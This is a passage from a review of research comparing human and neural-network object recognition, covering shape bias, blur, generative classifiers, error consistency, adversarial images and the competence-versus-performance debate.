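|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
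| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher ratio doesn't come only from worse recognition of texture. Accuracy on sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Unlike the painted styles of Stylized-ImageNet, these changes to the images resemble things people see every day, such as odd lighting and poor focus.

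The same work separated the effect of altering the training images from the effect of the learning objective. SimCLR learns without labels, by giving similar representations to differently altered copies of one photograph. Its shape bias was 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels in the usual way. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain SimCLR's higher shape bias.

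Even the texture-biased networks contained a lot of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, and it identified the shape in 66% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 81%. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read out than texture. The layers after the last convolutional layer discarded some of the shape information.

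### Growing up with blurred images

Much of what people see is blurred, because the eye has poor resolution away from the centre of gaze and is often out of focus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that CNNs rely too much on fine detail because their training photographs are nearly always sharp. They trained CNNs on both clear and blurry images. According to Wolff and colleagues, this training made the networks' errors slightly more human-like, but error consistency with people stayed well below 0.2.

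Training a network on blurred images helps it recognise blurred images, but this may just be practice with that distortion. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images made CNNs robust over a wide range of blur. This training improved their recognition of overall shape only slightly or not at all. Showing the blurred images first and the sharp ones later, in the order a baby would see them, helped little.

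Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated infancy more fully. They drew on decades of measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to age 25. They degraded each training image to match vision at a simulated age. In the main version, that age advanced by two months after each pass through the training set. The test images were always sharp.

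A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 34%. One version of the developmental training raised this to 70% and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A more extreme version reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. Developmental training also increased shape bias in eight other designs, including CNNs and vision transformers.

Blur contributed little. When the program simulated only the development of sharpness, shape bias was 41%, and adding colour raised it to 44%. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 73%, and simulating all three gave 85%. To simulate poor contrast sensitivity, the program applied a threshold to the striped wave patterns that make up an image, keeping mainly the strong ones. Lu and colleagues show that strong patterns carry most of an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture with little coherent shape.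 The small effect of blur fits Yoshihara and colleagues' result and that of Hermann and colleagues, who raised shape bias by less than six points with blur alone.

The effect of image order is less settled. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower than with the natural order, especially later in training. Yoshihara and colleagues found little benefit from ordering the images, but they varied only blur, which also had a small effect in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

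High shape bias can be misleading, so Lu and colleagues also tested networks on images in which the parts of a scene together form an abstract shape. A developmentally trained network identified the shape in 36.2% of these images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs. The developmental training therefore improved more than the score on cue-conflict images, but 36.2% is still low given that people recognise such shapes easily.

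*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the idea to models that learn from unlabelled video. Its training imitated infants' colour vision, sharpness of sight and experience of smoothly changing scenes. All three made the models more robust to distorted images, both separately and together.

### The design of the network

Replacing convolution with attention (the mechanism of transformers) didn't reduce texture bias in a test by Hermann and colleagues. Shape bias was 23.2% in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that used attention instead. Convolution had been a plausible cause of texture bias because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. The attention in this network was also local, so the test doesn't cover a standard vision transformer, in which distant patches exchange information from the start. Networks modelled on the primate visual system didn't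 have consistently higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 either. Three from the CORnet family scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

These results fit the earlier comparisons of CNNs and transformers, in which training mattered more than design. Design still has some effect, since AlexNet gave more shape answers than ResNet-50 in most of Hermann and colleagues' comparisons, whatever the learning objective.

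Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the max-pooling in an already trained network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Sawada and colleagues spread those values further apart, so that each result drew on a wider area of the image, and left the learned filters unchanged. They then trained only the last layer on each of six small image datasets.

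If this made the network use shape more, accuracy should have risen where shape matters most. It rose by 1.7 percentage points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and 1.6 on cartoon faces. It also fell by 3.7 points on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues attribute the losses on textures and dogs to greater shape bias. But the filters were trained with the old spacing, so the change may simply have disrupted them. Sawada and colleagues didn't use cue-conflict images or compare the network with people, and the small gains are weak evidence that it became more human-like.

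### Adding language without adding pictures

Vision-language models rely on shape more than networks trained on ImageNet labels do, but they also learn from far more images. To test the effect of language separately, Gowda and colleagues kept the training images and labels the same and added information from a language model whose parameters stayed fixed.

In one method, the language model turned a short description of each category into numbers. Training then rewarded the vision network for correct labels and for arranging its representations as the descriptions were arranged. If the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" were similar, for instance, images of cats and dogs should have similar representations too. The added penalty was

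$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

where $S_v$ holds the similarities between all pairs of the $N$ images in a batch and $S_l$ the similarities between their descriptions. In the other method, the vision network's output passed through part of the language model before classification.

Both methods shifted answers on cue-conflict images from texture towards shape. This suggests that language can affect which cue a network uses, even without more pictures. The first method is a better test of this because the second also adds a transformer block and changes the training procedure.

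How much accuracy improved depended on the network's architecture. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, the first method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a vision transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. Gowda and colleagues suggest that transformers already capture part of what the descriptions add. They didn't collect human answers, so it isn't known whether the networks' errors also became more like people's.

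### How an image generator classifies

All the networks discussed so far learned to tell things apart, whereas an image generator learns what pictures of a thing look like. Some vision scientists have long suspected that people recognise objects in a similar way, by working out what could have produced the image on the retina.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers without retraining them. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category for an image $x$ is the one under which $x$ itself is most probable. A generator can estimate this. Two of the three, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. For these, the test went as follows:

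1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. For each of the 16 categories, let the model remove the noise, with a caption such as "A bad photo of a cat".
3. Measure how far each cleaned picture is from the original test image.
4. Repeat with other random noise and other noise levels, and choose the category with the smallest average error.

In symbols, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

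where $x_t$ is the image with noise of level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the model's reconstruction for category $y$, and $w_t$ gives more weight to low noise. The average runs over noise levels and over the random noise $\epsilon$. For the cat with elephant skin, the caption "cat" wins if it helps the model restore the image better than "elephant" does. The third generator, Parti, computes the probability of the image directly. The method is far too slow for practical use, because the model has to process the image separately for every category.

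| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one phrase per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

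All three generators had a shape bias close to the human 96%. Imagen's errors were also more human-like than those of any earlier model, but Stable Diffusion's and Parti's were less human-like than those of CLIP with 80 phrases. CLIP's shape bias was 57% with 80 phrases, well below the generators'. With one phrase per category, which is what the generators used, it was 80%, much closer to theirs.

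The generators resembled people in some other ways. They could reconstruct the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as either animal, each facing the way people see it. But all three were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures and also had trouble generating them.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in training caused the high shape bias, because noise hides fine texture sooner than large outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test images and to 78% on noisy ones. However, with noisy test images its accuracy fell to 43% and its error consistency to 0.18, so the noise hadn't made its errors human-like. Jaini and colleagues also noted that their models differed in size, training data, image resolution and how they processed text, any of which could affect the comparison.

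### Blurring the test images

Image resolution mattered a great deal. The version of Imagen tested accepts images of only 64 by 64 pixels, while most other models accept 224 by 224. Shrinking an image that much removes every pattern that repeats more often than about once every seven original pixels. Imagen therefore received blurrier test images than most other models.

Wolff and colleagues put an openly available version of CLIP at the same disadvantage by blurring each test image, or by shrinking it to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again. They did not retrain the model.

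| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, normal images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. It halves the contrast of patterns that repeat every 13 pixels and almost erases those that repeat every 5. With more blur, shape bias kept rising but error consistency fell. Blur also made nearly all the other models they tested more human-like by both measures. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with blurred test images, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached after training with noise.

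Some of the improvement may come from accuracy alone. Blur lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and kappa can only be high if the two accuracies are similar. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse patterns instead of fine ones, error consistency was low, but accuracy also fell drastically, so this test doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of which patterns were removed. A better check would lower CLIP's accuracy by the same six points in a way unrelated to blur.

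Wolff and colleagues also used a program to search for the best possible filter by adjusting how much of each wave pattern to keep. The result was another low-pass filter, with an error consistency of 0.38. That score is probably a little too high because they fitted and tested the filter on the same images.

### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

To explain why this amount of blur works best, Wolff and colleagues compared it with human contrast sensitivity. An experimenter measures this by showing a person a striped pattern and lowering its contrast until the person can no longer see it. The fainter the stripes at that point, the higher the sensitivity. With plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When the pattern is only flashed briefly, they lose sensitivity especially to fine stripes, so their vision acts more like a blur filter.

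People in the 2021 benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, spanning 3 degrees of the visual field. Wolff and colleagues adapted a published formula for sensitivity to flickering stripes to a 200-millisecond flash. They then found the blur that best matched the resulting curve, giving more weight to coarse patterns because these are stronger in natural images. This blur had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that made CLIP's errors most human-like. When they used the sensitivity curve itself as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, about as high as with the best blur.

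This agreement is good evidence because the curve came from experiments with stripes, not from errors in naming objects. It suggests that the benchmark gave networks fine detail that the human participants could hardly see. The match is less direct than it looks, though, since the curve describes the faintest visible stripes and most patterns in a photograph are well above that limit. Wolff and colleagues' account also predicts that less blur will work best when people look for longer. They didn't test this, partly because people who looked for longer would make too few errors to compare.

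Blur from a small input can't explain the shape biases of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which were above 90% even though the models took images of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels. Their errors, however, were no more human-like than CLIP's. Low resolution therefore explains Imagen's errors better than it explains the generators' preference for shape. Brief exposure also can't explain why children with plenty of time extend a new word to objects of the same shape.

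### The best possible score

A kappa of 0.37 is close to the 0.43 between people, but 0.43 isn't the maximum, because a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose one of three people misses an easy picture through inattention. A model that answers as the other two did will agree with the group better than that person does.

Wolff and colleagues calculated how far this could go. They rewrote kappa between a model and person $j$ as

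$$\kappa_j = \frac{2(r_j - p\,q_j)}{p + q_j - 2p\,q_j}$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy, $q_j$ the person's, and $r_j$ the share of images both get right. For a fixed $p$, only $r_j$ can change. The ideal model should therefore be right on the images that most people get right, with some adjustment for differences in the people's accuracy. Wolff and colleagues found these images for every possible number of correct answers and kept the best result.

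The highest possible average kappa is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the highest possible kappa falls as accuracy rises. No model can therefore maximize both, so engineers who want the most accurate model and scientists who want the most human-like one will have to choose different models. The ideal model is given every participant's answers in advance, including random slips, so a real model couldn't be expected to reach 0.674.

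### Mixing two kinds of training

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) changed only the learning objective, using a single kind of network for both discriminative and generative training. Discriminative training teaches a network to tell categories apart, and generative training teaches it what images look like. Jaini and colleagues and Wolff and colleagues did not isolate the objective in this way.

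Softmax uses only the differences between the category scores $f(x)[y]$, so their overall level is free to carry other information. In this network it shows how plausible the image $x$ is:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. It's impossible to compute, but training doesn't need it. The program raises the scores of real images and lowers the scores of images that the network produces. To produce an image, the network starts from an earlier sample and adjusts it in 20 small, slightly random steps towards higher plausibility.

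Training then maximises a mixture of the two goals:

$$L = \alpha\, c\, L_G + (1-\alpha)\, L_D$$

$L_D$ rewards correct labels, $L_G$ rewards a good model of images, and $c$ keeps the two on a similar scale. The network learns only to label images when $\alpha = 0$ and only to model them when $\alpha = 1$. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$ and compared them with people on six tests.

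| Test | Human data | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---:|
| Image similarity | Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | How shiny a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | How answers to small photographs are spread (CIFAR-10H) | 0.8 |
| Distorted images | Which images people get wrong | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Cue-conflict images | Choice of shape or texture | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Useful regions | Where people click to show what identifies the object | 0.3 |

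The best match always came from a mix of label and generative training. The gloss test shows why it matters to keep the design fixed. In 2021 Storrs and colleagues found that a generative model predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a network trained on labels, but the two had different designs. When the design was the same, pure label training predicted the judgments better than pure generative training. An equal mixture did better than either, and better than the two older models.

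Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. Chang Ortega and colleagues think that local texture is often enough to choose a label, whereas a model of whole images also has to capture how the parts fit together. They also had the networks adjust the cue-conflict images to make them more plausible before classifying them. This raised shape bias further in networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.3 but had almost no effect at $\alpha = 0$.

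When training is purely generative ($\alpha = 1$), the part of the network that chooses a category receives no training, so the network's answers to cue-conflict images mean little. The gloss and similarity tests are fairer because they use the network's internal representations. The best $\alpha$ varies from 0.3 to 0.8, and Chang Ortega and colleagues came up with their explanation for this variation only after seeing the results.

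The experiment only partly answers Wolff and colleagues. Within each test, all the networks received equally sharp images, so blur can't explain the differences between them, and the objective does matter. But the mixed networks' errors were less human-like than those of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from much more data. CLIP, which had no generative training, made even more human-like errors than those two when it was given blurred images.

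The two explanations may also overlap. When the mixed networks adjusted an image to make it more plausible, fine texture faded and the large shapes remained, much as they do under blur. Generative training may therefore work partly by making a network give less weight to fine detail. If so, blurring the test images for all 11 networks should remove most of the differences between them.

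## When does a difference in behaviour show a difference in knowledge?

A difference in behaviour is good evidence of a difference in knowledge only when researchers have ruled out other causes, such as poor eyesight, too little time or strange answer options. Some differences between people and networks have shrunk under fairer tests, but people and networks still tend to get different images wrong. Networks' well-known failure to judge whether two shapes are the same turned out to depend on the network and its training.

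### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to people and networks. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", although it follows the same rules as shorter sentences they understand easily. They know the grammar but can't hold enough of the sentence in memory. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

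Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that things fall. Psychologists therefore showed infants staged scenes in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them, which suggests that they already expected unsupported things to fall.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, not just the ability to speak.

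Firestone recommends the same care with networks. Researchers can give the network human limits, give people the network's limits, or give each a different version of the task.

### Networks with a simulated eye

A network receives exact pixel values, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. This matters for adversarial images, which someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a network answer "gibbon", but people don't notice the change. Such a pattern is often too weak to change any pixel on an ordinary screen, so people's failure to notice it is poor evidence about how they recognise pandas.

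*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) looked for alterations that human eyes could detect. The researchers gave CNNs a simulated retina, which blurred each image more towards its edges, as the eye does. A program then altered photographs so that ten CNNs would all make the same mistake, such as classifying a cat as a dog or a spider as a snake. It could change each pixel by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see the change, but anyone with time to look would still call the cat a cat.

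The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two categories. For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues also turned the added pattern upside down. The flipped pattern changes the picture just as much but hardly affects networks. Most participants made more errors when the pattern was the right way up. The effect was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

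In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the category the program had targeted more often than chance, so the pattern did more than make the pictures harder to see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* later reported a similar effect, also using brief views.

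Firestone presents this as a case where a difference shrank once the networks had human limits. The demonstration isn't clean, because the alterations also had to fool ten networks, they were large enough to see, and the participants had very little time. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the simulated retina mattered, but they didn't test people on images made without it. The effect was also small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassify such images with high confidence. Wolff and colleagues' experiment with blurred test images applies human limits more cleanly, because they left the model unchanged.

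Poor eyesight can't explain every odd response. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, obvious changes to images without changing the network's correct answers. One CNN stayed 100% accurate, with almost complete confidence, on small photographs that the changes had reduced to coloured noise. A pilot study with five people suggested that humans do much worse on such images. But a second network of a different design recognised only about 49% of the most altered ones. The results therefore reflect quirks of one network more than a general difference between networks and people.

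### People with a network's labels

A network trained on ImageNet has to assign one of its labels even to a meaningless pattern, and can't describe it as "some stripes on a swirl". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people under the same restriction would give the same strange answers. They used 48 patterns that a program had evolved until AlexNet classified them with high confidence as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel".

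About 200 people took part in each experiment. In the first, they saw a pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the next experiment, they chose between AlexNet's first- and second-ranked labels, and 91% of participants did better than chance. Another version asked people what the image was and offered all 48 labels. By Zhou and Firestone's count, 90% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

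Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between what something looks like and what it looks to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The output of the networks they tested can't show this distinction, because it is always the label that fits best. The label "bagel" may therefore mean only that the image is more like a bagel than like anything else on the list.

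Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. In the experiments with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone who matched AlexNet on at least two of the 48 patterns, plus half of those who matched it once. Let $K$ be the number of matches that a blindfolded person would get by guessing. The share of blindfolded people who would count as agreeing with AlexNet is then

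$$P(K \geq 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(K=1) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

On average, people chose AlexNet's label for about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments agreed with AlexNet on half or more of the patterns. Some of the agreement came from patterns that clearly resembled their label, such as one labelled "chain-link fence".

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and changed the alternative labels. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet called "volcano", the alternatives were now "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time with these competing labels, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

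Agreement between people and the network also depended on the pattern. For the same ten labels, it was well above chance for the patterns that people thought looked most like the object, and below chance for those they thought looked least like it. The network was equally confident about both. In a later experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 patterns on which ten networks largely agreed. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the choices included competing labels.

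Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels that, judged by eye, resembled the patterns. This makes it difficult for people to agree with the network, just as random labels make it easy. But the network also had these labels available when it gave its own choice over 99% confidence. People seem to notice that a pattern could be any of several things, while the network's output singles out one. Having to choose from a fixed list explains why a network labels a meaningless pattern, but usually not why it chooses that particular label.

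### A different task for each

Giving people and networks an identical test can be unfair. Psychologists who study reward offer water to rats and stickers to children, because the same reward would not motivate both. Firestone argues that images may also need to be adjusted to suit whoever is being tested, and gives the example of minimal patches, the smallest pieces of a photograph that an observer can still recognise.

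In 2016 Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane, for instance, from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel. When the patch was made slightly smaller, people's accuracy dropped sharply, while the accuracy of CNNs on the same patches fell gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on indivisible visual features and networks don't.

Ullman and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest image patches that people could still recognise. When these patches were made slightly smaller or less sharp, people's accuracy dropped sharply, but the accuracy of the networks they tested did not. However, they had chosen the patches by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a CNN to find the smallest patches that the network could recognise.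 The network's accuracy also dropped sharply when these patches were reduced, so the sudden drop is not unique to people. People and networks still needed different patches, so they rely on different parts of the picture.

### Objects in unusual poses

Networks that pass an image through their layers once have no equivalent of a second look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how much a longer look helps people. They made 147 images from three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, some showing the object upright and others at an odd angle. The observer chose between two labels for each image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

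All 24 participants first saw images briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a mask. They then saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
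| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

At 40 milliseconds, people lost nearly all of their advantage over the five vision networks. Some of the improvement without a time limit may have come from having already seen the images once and being able to read the two labels while looking. Neither factor applies to the difference between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the brain gather more evidence or use its feedback connections.

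Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, which biased the test somewhat against networks. But on the poses that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks still scored 82%, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect.

People and networks again made different errors despite equal accuracy. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it hadn't, but people did about equally well on both, even with a viewing time of 40 milliseconds. Error consistency was also higher among the networks than between networks and people. This fits Klein and colleagues' finding that people and networks already fail on different images at very short viewing times.

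Giving the five networks more time changes nothing, because they have no way to use it, so we can't conclude that they have the human competence and lack only time. If people use the time to check an interpretation against the whole object, they have an ability that these networks lack. Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, nearly matches people on this test, but its score doesn't show how it does so. Later multimodal models are much stronger.

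### Same or different?

Firestone's example of missing competence is judging whether two shapes are the same. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine CNNs on visual puzzles made from simple outlines. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other. But they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, and the best CNN was still at chance after a million.

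Firestone considered whether an unfair test could explain why the networks did worse than people. Poor human eyesight couldn't explain the gap, since people did better. People and networks chose from the same two labels. The task also wasn't specially suited to people, because ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that these CNNs probably lacked the competence, but allowed that another test might still reveal it.

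Later results support this conclusion only for certain networks. By 2021 other researchers had trained CNNs to make same-or-different judgments. But *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) reports that these networks mostly succeeded on images that resembled their training examples and failed on others.

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues got much better results by starting with networks already trained on large image collections. They fine-tuned each network on pairs of one kind of object and tested it on other kinds as well. Networks trained from scratch on random squiggles were still at chance on new squiggles. The table shows results for a vision transformer that started with CLIP's training on images and text. The test objects were always new, and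 guessing gives 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The transformer could compare almost anything in the test after fine-tuning on squiggles, but it performed at chance on squiggles after fine-tuning on photographs. Photographs also differ in colour and texture, so the network could learn to compare those and ignore shape. A researcher who had tried only photographs might have concluded that the network couldn't learn to compare shapes.

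The evidence for a general concept of sameness is good but incomplete. The scores are medians of five training runs, and one of the five on squiggles generalised much less well. "Same" meant identical pixel by pixel, a narrow version of the concept. But some models scored up to 90% on realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects without training on them.

Harder tests gave mixed results. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a CLIP transformer failed to reach high accuracy on seven of 13 unfamiliar sets of shapes. *Mind the GAP* (2024) tested a network that examines an image in a series of glimpses. It performed fairly consistently on 13 unfamiliar sets and was only slightly less accurate on straight lines and rectangles. The 2018 failure was real but limited to particular CNNs trained in a particular way, and deep networks in general can learn to judge sameness.

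### Can a hidden competence be ruled out?

The claim that a system has an ability it never shows is hard to disprove, because a defender can always suggest another obstacle. Funke and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network was 99.95% accurate on new images of the same kind and did well on several variations, such as outlines with more corners. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines.

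This suggests that the network had not learned what "closed" means. A BagNet, which can use only small patches, also reached nearly 90% on the original images, so the task didn't require following the whole outline. In the training images, a line that ended on a short segment always belonged to an open outline, and the BagNet could use this cue. The ResNet-50 probably didn't depend much on it, since it still did well on a variation where the BagNet failed. Funke and colleagues concluded that it is as hard to prove that a network lacks a concept as to prove that it has one.

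Still, one can test a claim of hidden competence if it includes a specific obstacle. If poor hand control hides a baby's knowledge, a test that doesn't use the hands should reveal it. If the baby fails that test too, the claim loses support. Repeated failures can make the claim very unlikely, as they did with Nim, though they don't strictly disprove it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids asking whether a machine "knows" anything, but it raises the question of which conditions count as ideal. They discount a failure because of a task demand only if that demand lowers performance and isn't part of the ability being tested.

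A researcher can test a language model's grammar in two ways. One is to show it the phrases "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better. The other is to check which phrase the model gives the higher probability. Models often do better on the second test. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it, so failing the first test doesn't show that the model doesn't know the grammar.

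A harder case is that language models do worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet is in an unfamiliar order. Some researchers took this as evidence that the models can't reason by analogy. Others replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly. The two sides disagree partly about whether the ability being tested includes such counting, and a higher score alone wouldn't resolve that.

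Similarly, a multimodal model may get a picture puzzle wrong because it misread the picture. *VRIQ* (2026) therefore separately checks whether the model described the picture correctly. GPT-5.2 does the checking, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions.

A system can also fail because it has too little time. Millière and Rathkopf describe a language model that fails a question after a few rounds of internal computation and answers it correctly after more. Its settings stay the same, so it already had the capacity to answer when it failed. Unlike this model, the vision networks in the pose experiment couldn't use extra time.

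Retraining is weaker evidence of hidden competence because it changes the network. Firestone cites the experiments in which training on repainted photographs gave CNNs a shape bias, and concludes that CNNs could have used shape all along. But those experiments show only that CNNs can learn to use shape, just as someone who speaks Mandarin after a year of lessons didn't know it beforehand. The infants in the puppet-show experiment, by contrast, needed no training to show what they knew.

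Researchers can better assess what information a network already has by leaving it unchanged and training a simple classifier on its representations. Tartaglini and colleagues did this with CLIP, and the classifier judged whether objects were the same with 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the kind of object. The information was therefore present before any fine-tuning. But the classifier had learned how to use it, so this doesn't prove that CLIP could make the judgment by itself.

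### Comparing machines with an ideal human

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. For example, they object that networks need millions of training images while a child can learn from one example. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner replies that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and that the baby's brain may replay the experience during sleep, so it could count as tens of thousands of examples.

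Most of the experiments on distorted images measured people's accuracy, so this criticism applies less to them, but it does apply to some of the conclusions that researchers draw. Funke and colleagues, for instance, found that people scored 88% and 91% on closed outlines with black and white lines. The researchers plausibly expected people to do well on the other variations too, but they didn't measure this.

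Even measured human scores can be misleading. For example, the silhouette icons in the cue-conflict test may have encouraged people to classify images by shape. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe an image-classification study whose claim to beat human performance was based on testing one person. They recommend giving people and machines matching trials, running a pilot study first and reporting how much people differ from each other.

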